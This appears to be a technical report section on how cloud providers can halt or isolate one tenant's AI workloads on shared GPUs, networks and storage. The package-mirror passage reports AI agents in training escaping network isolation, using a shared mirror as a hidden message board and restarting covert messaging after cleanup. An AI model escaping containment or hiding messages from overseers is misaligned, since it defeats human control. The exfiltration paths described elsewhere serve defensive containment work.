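When tenants share a GPU, the provider has to stop one tenant's work while the chip keeps running another's. The table compares the main ways of dividing a GPU. It is based largely on *Concepts*, part of NVIDIA's guide to MIG, and on Red Hat's account of AMD's chips. MPS, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, runs several programs on a GPU at once. A vGPU is a virtual GPU that software on the hypervisor presents to a VM.

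| Method | How it divides the GPU | What tenants still share | How to stop one tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns | Compute units, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth | Kill its programs |
| MPS | Up to 48 programs run together | Scheduling hardware, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth | Kill its programs, at some risk to the others |
| vGPU | Each VM gets a virtual GPU, through time-slicing or MIG | Depends on which of the two it uses | Destroy its VM |
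| MIG | Up to seven hardware partitions | Driver, firmware, power and the link to the server | Kill its programs |
| AMD partitions | The GPU appears to the server as several devices | Firmware, power and the physical link | Destroy its VM |

Time-slicing gives each program its own address space but does not reserve memory for it. In NVIDIA's tutorial, three teams each request a third of the GPU, but the hardware does not enforce these shares, so each program has to limit its own memory use. Stopping one tenant is straightforward because the driver can discard its program and give its time slices to the others.

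MPS is riskier for other tenants. NVIDIA states that MPS does not isolate errors, so a fault in one program can bring down others. Killing a program halfway through a calculation may cause such a fault. A provider that uses MPS to combine jobs from different tenants therefore cannot promise that stopping one job will leave the others unharmed.

MIG makes a much firmer division. It splits the GPU's memory into eight slices and its compute units into seven, and builds each partition from a fixed combination of the two. On an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the smallest partition has one slice of each, which gives it 5 gigabytes and a seventh of the computing power. A larger one has three compute slices and four memory slices. According to NVIDIA (2025), each partition also has its own section of the L2 cache (fast memory on the chip), its own memory controllers and its own route between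 them. This should prevent a tenant that floods its memory with requests from slowing its neighbors.

These protections apply between what NVIDIA calls GPU instances. A provider can divide a GPU instance into compute instances, but those share memory, so two tenants should never be in the same GPU instance. MIG also blocks direct transfers between GPUs over NVLink or the server's internal PCIe connections, which are two of the paths a provider would need to cut to isolate a workload. Network cards can still reach a partition's memory.

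AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* overstates the isolation between partitions when it tells customers that a workload in one cannot affect a workload in another. Researchers have measured leaks between partitions, and Red Hat warns that faulty GPU firmware can cause crashes across tenants. Partitions also share a driver unless the provider places each one in a separate VM with its own driver.

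### Removing a partition while its neighbors run

Killing the tenant's programs is enough to halt its work in a MIG partition. The provider can then remove the empty partition by deleting its compute instances, followed by its GPU instance. NVIDIA states that removing a partition does not affect the others, but users have reported trouble with it.

In *Issue with Destroying Idle MIG Instance After Previous Use on A100*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user split an A100 in two and ran the same test program in both halves. After stopping the program in one half, the user could delete that half's compute instance but not its GPU instance, which the system listed as still in use. *Unable to destroy compute instances after running collocated jobs with MIG* describes a similar fault on an H100, which the poster, Ties, encountered after training models in two partitions at once. Ties could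 still run jobs in the partitions but could not delete them or reset the GPU, and found no program that was using it. The person who replied suspected that something hidden was still using the GPU and explained that a GPU can't be reset while it is in use.

Two forum posts are too few to show how common the problem is. In both cases the original work had already stopped, so a halt would have succeeded. But a partition that can still run jobs is safely closed only after the provider has blocked the tenant's access to it.

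Common management software can make removal more disruptive than necessary. *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's tool for changing partitions in Kubernetes clusters requires the whole GPU to be idle. A provider using this tool during a quarantine would have to save and stop every neighbor's job on the GPU, change the layout and restart those jobs. On the paper's test system, changing the layout alone took 100 to 120 seconds, and saving and reloading fairly small models added a few seconds each.

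A better method is to kill the target's programs, block new ones, and leave the empty partition in place until the neighbors finish. The provider loses some rent in the meantime, possibly more than the partition's size suggests, because MIG partitions can only start at certain positions on the chip. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) describes an A100 on which a single-slice partition in the second position prevents the provider from creating a four-slice one. Losing this rent is still a much smaller harm than interrupting a neighbor.

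AMD's Instinct GPUs can instead use single-root input/output virtualization (SR-IOV), which makes one physical device appear to the server as several. The hypervisor gives each of these to a different VM. Red Hat considers the separation between drivers more complete than MIG's but notes that SR-IOV slows the GPU more. In a quarantine, the provider can destroy the target's VM, along with the driver inside it, without touching the driver that a neighbor is using.

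### When the provider can't see inside

Some tenants don't want their provider to be able to read their work. Confidential computing gives them a VM whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor can't obtain. On AWS machines that use AMD's version, each VM has its own key. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including in MIG partitions.

Confidential computing protects a workload's secrecy and guards against tampering, but it doesn't guarantee that the workload will keep running. The hypervisor still controls when a confidential VM's processors run, and the provider still controls the power and the network. The provider can destroy the VM much as it would any other.

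Confidential computing makes it harder to decide which VMs to halt and to investigate afterward. If someone reports that a stolen model is running somewhere in a cluster, the provider can't search the memory of confidential VMs to find it. The provider has to rely on billing records, network traffic and power use, or stop every VM the suspected tenant holds. Freezing a confidential VM also preserves much less for investigators, since a copy of its memory is unreadable without the key.

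Attestation, a cryptographic method by which a machine proves which software it started with, could make up for part of this. A regulator could require certain customers to run only approved software, and the provider could, without reading the tenant's data, halt any VM that failed to prove it was doing so. But the proof normally covers only the software present at startup. If an approved program later loads a stolen model's weights, the proof could remain valid unless the program also measures and reports what it loads.

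### Clearing the hardware for the next tenant

After a quarantine, the provider will want to rent out the hardware again. NVIDIA tells providers to wipe a machine's memory, erase its local drives and make sure that the firmware on every device is in a known good state. Firmware is the low-level software stored on components such as the BMC, the network cards and the GPUs. Checking it matters most after a bare metal rental, because a tenant with full control of a server may have altered it. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the alteration, and the old tenant could use it to spy on the next one or regain access to the machine.

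NVIDIA recommends two checks when a machine starts. With secure boot, each piece of software verifies the signature of the next before loading it, so the machine runs only code that the provider or a trusted supplier has signed. Because this fails if someone has stolen the signing key, measured boot also records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that loads and stores it in a security chip.

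The provider's control plane can then request the chip's record and compare the fingerprints in it with the expected values. The request includes a fresh random number so that an intruder can't replay an old response. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but the check doesn't repair it. NVIDIA wants these checks on every processor that runs an operating system, including the BMC and the DPU, because checking only the main processor would miss an attacker hiding in another.

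Clearing a shared GPU is harder. The provider can't reset it while a neighbor is using it, and replacing its firmware would affect every tenant on the chip. If the provider suspects that the target tampered with the GPU, it has to wait for the neighbors to finish, move them to other hardware, or interrupt them. Halting the target might take seconds, but confirming that the hardware is safe to reuse could take as long as the longest neighboring job.

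Wiping hardware also destroys evidence. When a customer deletes a disk at Nebius, the data is immediately and permanently lost, although Nebius keeps a log of the customer's actions for 24 months. A provider under an order to preserve evidence should copy or remove the local drives before wiping a server, and it may have to keep a suspicious server out of service until investigators have examined its firmware.

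## Separating and cutting a tenant's networks and storage

Halting all of a tenant's machines also ends their network traffic. But if the provider wants to keep a workload running or frozen for investigators, it has to close every path out of the workload, and different software controls each one. The provider should usually cut off the frontend network first because it has a route to the internet, and a server could send out a one-terabyte model over it in under a minute.

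### The frontend network

All tenants' frontend traffic runs over the same cables and switches. Providers usually separate it with VXLAN (Virtual Extensible LAN), which wraps each packet in a second packet carrying the number of the tenant's virtual network. The number has 24 bits, so a cluster can have

2²⁴ = 16,777,216

virtual networks. VLANs, an older method, use 12 bits and allow about 4,000. Devices at the edge of the network, either switches or DPUs, add the outer packet and later remove it. They deliver the contents only to machines on the virtual network with that number.

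The edge devices share each machine's location through a system called Ethernet VPN (EVPN). Each device keeps a separate routing table for each tenant, known as a VRF (virtual routing and forwarding). One tenant's packets can't reach another tenant's machines because the first tenant's table has no route to them.

The provider can cut a tenant off by withdrawing the routes that lead out of the tenant's virtual network. If it withdraws them one by one, it must include the default route, which handles every address the routing table doesn't list. The tenant's machines can still reach each other, which helps if investigators want to watch a system run. Alternatively, the provider can detach the machines from the virtual network, which also separates them from one another.

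Security rules are more precise. They allow or block traffic by address, port and direction, so a provider could block everything except a connection from an investigator's computer. The provider has to block outbound connections as well as inbound ones, since many clouds allow all outbound traffic by default. Many firewalls also keep a list of approved connections and apply new rules only to new connections, so an upload that began before the quarantine could continue until the provider clears that list.

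Rules that name an address can also fail when Kubernetes restarts a container at a different address. KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), an interview with the engineer Landon Clipp, describes a platform whose rules use a workload's Kubernetes identity instead, so a block still applies after a restart. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to rely on firewalls without giving each tenant its own virtual network, because a single mistake can then expose one tenant to another.

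### Why providers move the rules to DPUs

A bare metal tenant has root access (full administrator rights), so it could delete any network rules the provider enforces in the node's operating system. A tenant with root access inside a VM is less of a problem, because the provider can enforce the rules in the hypervisor.

With a DPU, the provider can enforce network rules on the network card, which has its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a setup for its BlueField cards in which all traffic between the node and the network goes through a virtual switch that the DPU controls. The provider can block the tenant at that switch without relying on the node.

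For speed, the virtual switch examines only the first packet of each new flow. It then gives the card's hardware a rule that lets the remaining packets bypass the DPU's processor. A provider blocking a tenant must make sure these hardware rules are removed too, so a test of the quarantine should include a large transfer already under way.

Restarting the DPU could also undo a quarantine. It blocks all of the node's traffic at startup, but NVIDIA notes that traffic resumes once the virtual switch has loaded its default rules. The provider therefore has to save the blocking rules where the DPU will load them after a restart.

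A DPU protects the provider only if the tenant can't control it. BlueField DPUs ship in host-trusted mode, which assumes that the node's administrator works for the data center. On bare metal, that administrator is the tenant. Zero-trust mode instead bars the node from managing the card. The provider can apply this mode's restrictions one at a time, but the table assumes that all of them are on.

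| What a tenant with root access can do | Host-trusted mode | Zero-trust mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the DPU's processor through RShim, a private link inside the server | Yes | No |
| Install new firmware on the card | Yes | No |
| Turn the DPU into an ordinary network card | Yes, unless the provider locks this option | No |
| Read the card's hardware counters | Yes | No |
| Switch the DPU out of its current trust mode | No | No |

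Turning the DPU into an ordinary network card is especially serious because, on a BlueField-3, it shuts down the processor that runs the virtual switch and so disables the provider's rules. The change takes effect only after a reset, but a bare metal tenant can often restart its own server.

The provider should choose zero-trust mode before the tenant arrives. According to *mlxprivhost*, NVIDIA's guide to the tool that applies the restrictions, most of them take effect immediately, but closing RShim requires a power cycle. A provider that discovers RShim open during an emergency would have to power-cycle the node to close it, losing the running workload it wanted to preserve.

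Reinstalling the node's operating system doesn't remove software that a tenant has installed on the DPU, because it overwrites the node's drives, while the DPU's operating system and firmware are on the DPU's own storage. In host-trusted mode, the node can even install a complete new system on the DPU through RShim, using a procedure that NVIDIA documents. Nanos and colleagues found RShim exposed on at least one commercial host, and they recommend reinstalling the DPU's software and firmware between tenants.

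If the provider doubts that a DPU is obeying commands, it can disable the network switch port that the DPU is connected to. This works whatever the tenant has done to the DPU, as long as the tenant can't log in to the switch. But it cuts off the entire node, so it is suitable only when the tenant has the node to itself.

### Partition keys on an InfiniBand backend

In NVIDIA's reference design, BlueField-3 DPUs handle the frontend, so the backend needs separate controls. Many AI clusters run the backend on InfiniBand, which doesn't use VLANs or VXLAN. A central program called the subnet manager assigns addresses, works out routes and gives every port a table of partition keys (P_Keys). Each ordinary data packet carries a key, and the receiving port drops the packet if its own table has no match.

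In a 16-bit partition key, 15 bits identify the partition and the remaining bit shows whether the port is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every port in the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members. If a shared service's port is a full member and the tenants' ports are limited members, the tenants' machines can all reach the service without reaching each other.

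NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, part of the manual for its InfiniBand management software, describes a default partition that every node's ports join as full members. Giving a tenant a private partition doesn't remove that tenant from the default one, so if the provider overlooks this, tenants can still communicate through the default partition.

To cut off the tenant, the provider changes the partition settings and the subnet manager updates the ports' tables. A tenant with 16 eight-GPU nodes typically has

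16 × 8 = 128

backend ports, one for each GPU. If the provider misses two of them, the two can still communicate with each other. The provider could also change all 128 ports to limited membership and make an investigator's machine a full member. The tenant's nodes could then no longer reach each other, but the investigator could still reach all of them.

Removing a key also stops connections that are already open, including direct reads of another node's memory (remote direct memory access, or RDMA), because ports check the key on every packet. The sending program doesn't get an error immediately, because its network card resends the data several times before reporting that the connection has failed. NVIDIA's communication library for AI training typically waits about 4.3 seconds before each of seven retries, so the error may take half a minute to appear. A provider testing the cutoff should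 therefore watch the ports' traffic counters instead of waiting for the job to crash.

Partition keys don't control the packets that configure the network itself. Other keys protect those functions, and Nanos and colleagues list what each is for:

- The management key (M_Key) prevents an unauthorized machine from changing a device's settings. Without it, a tenant with root access might be able to restore the partition key that the provider has just removed.
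- The SA_Key protects sensitive operations in the subnet manager's database, such as adding or deleting records.
- The VS_Key protects the equipment maker's diagnostic tools, which can reveal the layout of the network.
- The AM_Key limits which switches can combine data from different GPUs while it is in transit.

In their audits, Nanos and colleagues found two networks with incorrect keys. One defense is to keep the management tools off the node. NVIDIA says those tools work only from the DPU's side when an InfiniBand card runs in DPU mode. But SuperNICs, the BlueField cards that NVIDIA designed for backend networks, ship configured as ordinary network cards, so providers can't assume they have this protection.

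### Ethernet backends

Some clusters use Ethernet for the backend instead, and separate tenants with the same VXLAN, EVPN and routing tables as on the frontend. *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a reference design from the network maker Juniper, has one version that gives each tenant whole servers and another that divides a server's GPUs among tenants. If tenants have whole servers, Juniper considers it sufficient to put each tenant's connections in a separate routing table on the switches. If they share servers, the provider also has to block the direct connections between GPUs inside the machine.

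To cut a tenant off the network, the provider has to remove the tenant's connections from every switch, and the wiring makes it easy to miss one. GPU 1 in every server connects to the first switch, GPU 2 to the second, and so on, because this shortens the routes that training traffic usually takes. Even a tenant with a single eight-GPU server is therefore connected to eight switches. Juniper groups servers and their eight switches into units called stripes, so a tenant with servers in two stripes is connected to 16 switches.

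If the quarantine misses one of the eight switches in a stripe, the GPUs attached to that switch can still communicate at 400 gigabits per second. The other seven GPUs in each server may be able to use the same connection, because common communication software can first pass data to whichever GPU has the best route. Each server would then have an eighth of its normal backend bandwidth, which is slow for training but enough to move a one-terabyte model to another server in about 20 seconds. The backend normally has no route to the internet, so moving the model out of the cluster would still require another node.

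### NVLink inside a server

In eight-GPU servers, NVLink connects the GPUs through chips called NVSwitches. If two tenants share a server, a program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions and sets up the switches so that data can't cross from one partition to another. NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager* manual (2025) describes a shared NVSwitch model, in which Fabric Manager runs in a service VM belonging to the provider. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, a guide for a cloud platform that uses this model, confirms that tenants' VMs receive GPUs but can't see the switches.

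On H100, B200 and B300 servers, the standard partitions have one, two, four or eight GPUs. There is one way to use all eight together, and there are two standard groups of four, four groups of two and eight single GPUs, which makes

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15

possible partitions. The provider can define different groups in a configuration file. Single-GPU partitions have no NVLink connections. In an older arrangement without a service VM, H100 and B300 servers support only VMs with one GPU or all eight.

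To close a partition on an H100 or newer server, the provider shuts down the tenant's VM, tells Fabric Manager to deactivate the partition, and resets the GPUs if the shutdown didn't already do so. Deactivation disables the partition's routes through the switches. Because this procedure begins by stopping the VM, it can't isolate a running workload. While the workload runs, its isolation over NVLink depends on the partition having been set up correctly from the start, so that the tenant's GPUs connect only to each other.

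Stopping Fabric Manager doesn't stop NVLink traffic. NVIDIA designed the switches to keep working if the program crashes, which protects neighboring tenants but also keeps the target's GPUs connected. When Fabric Manager restarts in its recovery mode, the provider has 60 seconds to send it a list of the active partitions. Fabric Manager then allows traffic only in the listed partitions, so an outdated list could restore one that the provider meant to close.

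NVIDIA provides an audit tool that reads the switches' routing tables and counts the connections between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it regularly as partitions open and close. The tool's results would be better evidence for a regulator than Fabric Manager's report that a command succeeded, but the tool doesn't work on B200 or B300 servers.

On H100 and later servers, the GPUs in a tenant's VM still communicate with Fabric Manager, the software that controls the switches, even when the switches are hidden from the tenant. The GPUs send it special packets over NVLink, partly so that it can adjust the switches to the workload. A flaw in how Fabric Manager handles those packets could let a tenant attack it. The manual doesn't report any such attack.

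### NVLink across a rack

In a 72-GPU rack, where NVLink joins all the trays, the control software runs on one of the switch trays. A partition can contain any set of GPUs, not just groups of one, two, four or eight, but a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time. The default settings put every GPU in a single partition at startup (NVIDIA, 2025). A provider renting out parts of a rack must replace it with separate partitions for its tenants.

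The provider can cut off a GPU by removing it from its partition, which shuts down its NVLink connections. NVIDIA's maintenance procedure for a faulty tray also moves the tray's GPUs into an empty partition, and a provider could use the same procedure for quarantine. However, NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts workloads and advises pausing them first, so the change may crash the job that investigators want to observe.

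Commands on the switch can keep running in the background after returning a successful response, so the provider has to check the partition to confirm that the change is complete. If the control software crashes partway through removing a GPU, it finishes the removal when it restarts, but if it crashes before starting, nothing changes and the provider has to send the command again.

A wrong restart setting could reconnect every tenant in the rack. By default, the software restores the saved partitions after a restart. If a provider sets it to erase them instead and the default partition is still enabled, all the GPUs rejoin that partition. The partition settings are saved on only one switch tray, so the software can't recover them if it restarts on another tray.

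NVLink partitions don't block every connection between GPUs in a rack. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets two GPUs attached to the same processor both use part of that processor's memory, even if the GPUs are in different partitions. This bypasses a safeguard and breaks the isolation between VMs. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off unless the partition consists of whole trays.

NVIDIA recommends resetting a GPU when it moves from one tenant to another. The reset clears the GPU's memory and any routing information left over from its old partition.

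### Tests on B300 servers

Independent measurements of NVLink partitions are rare. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested them on an eight-GPU B300 server with confidential computing turned on. Both work at Phala, whose software launched the VMs in the tests. The paper is mostly about performance, and it finds that confidential computing barely slows GPU calculations but cuts VM-to-GPU transfers from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

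The server offered the expected 15 partitions, and opening or closing one took 10 to 20 seconds per tenant. Inside a tenant with two GPUs, data moved over NVLink at 510 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang then ran two such tenants at the same time. Each could see only its own two GPUs, and neither could see the network cards that manage the switches.

This is good evidence that the partitions work in normal use, but the researchers didn't try to break out of one, and they ran each measurement only once. They started two four-GPU tenants side by side but couldn't run GPU programs in them. A bug involving outdated information in Fabric Manager also kept them from testing a workload on all eight GPUs. A provider with outdated partition records could make the same kind of mistake during a quarantine.

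Another of their results shows why closing one path isn't enough. When NVLink was off, the communication software automatically switched to an ordinary network connection at about 10 megabytes per second. This is roughly 50,000 times slower, but a one-terabyte model could still cross it in

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A provider that closed NVLink and saw the job slow to a crawl might wrongly conclude that it had isolated the GPUs.

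According to the paper, a tenant using confidential computing can check that its VM and GPUs are genuine and that its NVLink connections appear healthy, but it can't check which version of Fabric Manager set up its partition, how the provider configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contain. The provider controls all of these, so the tenant has to trust the provider to keep other tenants out.

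The tenant can't change its own partition, which is useful for quarantine. But neither the tenant nor a regulator can use the standard attestation reports to verify that the partition is closed, because those reports don't cover the switches. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a service VM that can prove which software it is running, and having it sign the routing settings. A regulator could then check the settings without relying on the provider's word.

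### Storage

Two machines with no network route between them can still communicate if they share a storage volume, because one can leave a file for the other to read. The provider therefore has to cut off the tenant's access to storage as well as to networks, without deleting anything an investigator may need.

Storage systems normally give each tenant its own volumes and check permissions when a machine connects. Changing a permission may not cut off a machine that has already mounted a volume (attached it to its file system), because some systems don't recheck permissions on each request. The provider should disconnect the machine at the storage server, since a tenant with root access can ignore a request to unmount the volume. Disconnecting the machine doesn't remove files already in its memory or on its local drives.

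A tenant can create a signed link to a file in web-accessible cloud storage that lets anyone with the link download the file until the link expires. Locking the tenant's account may not cancel the link, so the provider needs to block access to the files themselves. The provider should also look for scheduled jobs that copy the tenant's data to another account or region, because these run on the provider's machines and continue after the tenant's nodes lose their network connections.

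A separate storage network needs the same isolation as the cluster's other networks. Nanos and colleagues found storage systems that didn't enforce permissions between volumes, and tenants who could access the underlying network that carries everyone's virtual networks. On such a system, a provider could remove the target from its virtual network and still leave it able to reach the storage servers.

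The safest order is usually to block writing, take a snapshot of the volumes, and then block reading. But if the provider thinks someone is copying a model's weights out, it should block reading immediately. It can still take the snapshot afterward, because the snapshot doesn't depend on the tenant's access.

### Package mirrors, logs and monitoring

Nodes also depend on services that many tenants share. One is the package mirror, a server that supplies software libraries so that machines don't have to download them from the internet. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why providers shouldn't leave the mirror open during a quarantine, even though it can look harmless.

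According to Nanos and colleagues, an AI agent that had no internet access during training attacked OpenAI's package mirror on May 8 and found that it could write files there. Four days later another agent found its file, and other agents soon began using the mirror as a message board. By May 26 they had exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the mirror and cleared the messages on July 4. On July 8 the agents started another message board, this time writing messages in directory names. The agents belonged to one company, but tenants sharing a mirror could communicate the same way.

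A workload might still be able to send data out through a read-only package mirror. If a machine requests a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror may request it from the internet, and the package's name could contain a message. DNS servers have the same weakness. An isolated workload should lose access to both, or use separate copies that can't contact anything else.

Logs are harder to cut off because investigators need them. The provider should keep collecting the target's logs but stop the tenant from reading them, since a program can write any data to a log and so pass it to the tenant. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out this way, but a password or a short instruction would take a fraction of a second.

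Monitoring dashboards can also expose one tenant's data to another. Nanos and colleagues found one that showed tenants separately but used a single key that could read every tenant's data. Hiding the quarantined tenant's page on such a dashboard would still let anyone with the key read the data. The provider has to revoke the tenant's keys and enforce separation in the database that holds the measurements.

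The table summarizes the settings a provider would need to check for each path, including the management network, which tenants should never be able to reach.

| Path | What separates tenants | How to cut one off | What a missed setting leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend network | VXLAN, EVPN and a routing table for each tenant | Withdraw the tenant's routes or detach its machines | A default route or an approved connection can still carry data to the internet |
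| Rules on the DPU | A virtual switch on the network card | Block the node's traffic and delete the hardware rules for existing flows | In host-trusted mode, a tenant with root access can disable the rules |
| InfiniBand backend | Partition keys, protected by management keys | Remove the tenant's key from every port | The default partition can still connect the target to its neighbors |
| Ethernet backend | A routing table for each tenant on every switch | Remove the tenant's connections from all the switches | One missed switch can carry traffic for all the GPUs in a server |
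| NVLink in a server | Partitions set by Fabric Manager | Stop the VM, deactivate the partition and reset the GPUs | An outdated list can restore the partition after a restart |
| NVLink in a rack | Partitions set by software on a switch tray | Remove the GPUs from their partition and check the result | The default partition can rejoin all the GPUs, and shared processor memory can bypass partitions |
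| Storage | Separate volumes and permissions | Disconnect the machines at the storage server and block the files | Mounted volumes, signed links and scheduled copies may keep working |
| Package mirrors and address lookups | Permissions on a shared server | Block access or provide an isolated copy | Workloads can exchange messages or send data to the internet |
| Logs and monitoring | Permissions in the database | Keep collecting data but revoke the tenant's keys | The tenant can read messages that its workload hides in the logs |
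| Management network | No route from tenants' machines | Block the node's connection to its BMC | A tenant may be able to interfere with the provider's power controls |

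## Stopping one tenant while the others keep running

In a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 eight-GPU nodes, the target tenant rents 128 whole nodes as bare metal, an eighth of the cluster. It also has five MIG partitions on three inference nodes that it shares with other tenants, and it keeps its data and checkpoints on a storage system that all tenants use. An official orders the provider to quarantine the tenant.

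### The order of steps

1. List everything the target controls. The provider collects every account, node, partition, storage volume, key and scheduled job. Acting on one account warns the target, which could then use another that the provider hasn't found, so the list comes first. In an emergency, the provider should act on the machines it already knows about and keep searching.

2. Block new jobs. The provider sets the target's quota to zero and rejects its requests for machines. It then repeats the search, because the target may have started something during the first one.

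3. Revoke credentials. The target can no longer direct its machines from outside, but the resulting error messages also tell it that something is wrong, so the same script should go straight on to the networks before the target can send out a model.

4. Cut networks and storage. The frontend goes first, followed by storage and the 128 × 8 = 1,024 backend ports. The provider must keep its own management connection. On some servers the BMC shares a network port with the main system, so disabling that port would also block the command to turn off the power.

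5. Halt. The provider cuts power to the 128 nodes and kills the target's programs in the five partitions. The nodes won't all stop at the same moment, and if their networks were still open, the last ones running could react to the loss of the others.

6. Check. The provider confirms that each node is off, that no program of the target's remains on the shared GPUs, and that the revoked credentials no longer work.

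7. Confirm. The provider sends the official the time at which each machine stopped, the evidence for it, a record of the neighbors' jobs and a list of anything it could not verify.

If the only concern is an unauthorized training run, the provider still has to block new jobs first, but it can then halt the nodes before cutting their networks, since a few more seconds of access matter little. If the order is to isolate the workload, the provider leaves the nodes running and checks the network paths instead.

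The check matters because small failure rates add up. If the power command works on each node 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it works on all 128 is

0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.88.

About one in eight quarantines would leave at least one node running, and a single node is enough for a fully trained model to keep answering requests.

Power readings are a good way to find that node. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured an eight-GPU H100 node at 1.86 kilowatts when idle and 7.92 while training a language model (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). A model that answers only occasional requests might draw little more than an idle node, so a reading near zero is much stronger evidence that the workload has stopped than a low one. The provider should read each node separately, because one busy node would barely change the total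 for 128 nodes. Power readings can't confirm that a MIG partition has stopped, because work in neighboring partitions keeps the GPU busy, so the provider has to check which programs are running on the GPU.

### What the inventory can miss

The order names a company, but the provider's records list accounts, and the company might have a second one through a subsidiary, a startup it bought or an employee's credit card. Payment details, login addresses and reused access keys can link such accounts. But two unrelated companies may share a contractor or connect through the same private network service, and a provider that treats them as one customer will shut down the wrong company's work too. When the link is weak, the provider could block new jobs and large outbound transfers while it investigates.

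If the target tenant rents through a reseller, the provider has to either wait for the reseller to identify the tenant's nodes or stop all of the reseller's customers. The provider could avoid this choice by requiring resellers to label every node with a customer number. The number doesn't have to reveal who the customer is, as long as the reseller can match it to a legal name at any hour.

Some of the target's data may be on hardware that it no longer rents. Nodes in large clusters often fail, and the provider replaces them with spares. A node waiting for repair may no longer appear in the target's account even though its drives still hold a checkpoint. Backups and saved machine images are also easy to overlook.

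The provider also cannot stop copies at other companies, although its traffic logs may show a large transfer that suggests one exists. The official must learn of such a transfer quickly to send an order to the next provider.

A tenant whose service already runs at two sites may not need to start a new copy elsewhere. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran the same model on 80 H100s in Virginia and 80 in Illinois. When they limited the power of the Virginia GPUs, a load balancer automatically moved about a tenth of the requests to Illinois. Users of the Virginia site waited only about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin. A tenant with a similar arrangement could keep serving many of its users after a quarantine at one site, even though the provider would find every node on its list switched off.

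### When the target has only part of a machine

If the target tenant's VM has four of a node's eight GPUs and another tenant's VM has the other four, the provider can still lock the target's account and block its VM's network traffic. But it can't cut the node's power, disable the node's switch port or reinstall the node without stopping the other tenant. If the hypervisor stops responding, the provider has to choose between leaving the target running and stopping both tenants.

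Moving the neighbor is difficult too. Denneman (2026) explains in *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* that the platform binds particular GPUs to a VM for as long as the VM exists, so the provider would generally have to shut down the neighbor's VM and start another elsewhere. On the platform that Clipp described to KubeFM, VMs with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to start, although engineers later cut this to minutes.

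The two tenants also depend on the same NVLink hardware. On NVIDIA's B200 and B300 boards, every GPU has nine links to each of two switch chips, so turning off either chip would affect both tenants. The provider therefore has to rely on software to separate them.

If the target has six of the 18 trays (24 GPUs) in a 72-GPU rack, the provider can switch off those trays individually, so stopping the target is about as precise as on ordinary nodes. If two tenants share a tray, the provider has the same problem as when a tenant has half a node.

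Isolation is less precise, because NVIDIA advises pausing workloads before changing the rack's NVLink partitions, which could interrupt other tenants. If the target's partition was correct from the start, the provider can cut the target's other network connections first and change the partition after the target's trays are off.

The provider also needs to know which machines share a power supply and which share an NVLink domain. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta design that spreads one 72-GPU domain over two racks. Cutting power to one rack would remove half of the domain, and another tenant with GPUs in both racks would lose part of its job.

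### Actions that reach the neighbors

If the provider disconnects the wrong node, it can stop another tenant's entire training job. GPUs that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one, and Ardestani and colleagues note that limiting the power of a single GPU can slow all the others. If the job runs on 512 nodes with eight GPUs each, losing one node may stall all 4,096 GPUs, or the job may crash and restart from its last checkpoint.

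A less obvious risk is that resetting one GPU can affect others. This can happen on boards where AMD's direct links, called XGMI, connect the GPUs, depending on the firmware, the links and the traffic between the GPUs. In *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, AMD tells operators not to assume that the reset command confines a fault to one GPU.

The table lists actions that could disturb other tenants during a quarantine, along with more precise alternatives.

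| Action | Who else it can affect | More precise alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a GPU on a shared board | Tenants using GPUs linked to it | Stop the target's VM and postpone the reset |
| Restarting a backend switch | Every server connected to it | Remove the target's ports from the network |
| Reinstalling a shared host | Every tenant on the node | Stop the target and reinstall after the neighbors leave |
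| Cutting a rack's power | Every tray in the rack | Switch off the target's trays individually |
| Restarting the storage system | Every job that reads or writes data there | Disconnect the target's machines |
| Revoking a key that several tenants use | Every service that relies on the key | Give each tenant separate keys in advance |

Restarting a backend switch can disrupt tenants other than the target. In Juniper's design, it interrupts every server in the switch's group. Another tenant could lose an eighth of its connections on every node, even if none of its nodes is near the target's.

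A regulator should check each remaining tenant's jobs separately. Stopping one tenant frees capacity on shared storage and networks, which may speed up some of the other tenants' jobs. The average job speed could then show no slowdown even if one tenant's job had crashed.

### The drop in electricity demand

Stopping 128 nodes also removes a block of electricity demand. With the measurements from Latif and colleagues, the drop if the nodes become idle is

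128 × (7.92 − 1.86) ≈ 776 kilowatts,

and if the provider cuts their power it is

128 × 7.92 ≈ 1,014 kilowatts,

or about one megawatt. The power used for cooling would also fall, but more slowly.

The site already handles similar drops while the target is training. GPUs in a large job all pause at nearly the same time to exchange results, and *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, puts the almost instant fall in an H100's power at 80%. For 1,024 GPUs that each use up to 700 watts, this comes to

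1,024 × 700 × 0.8 ≈ 573,000 watts,

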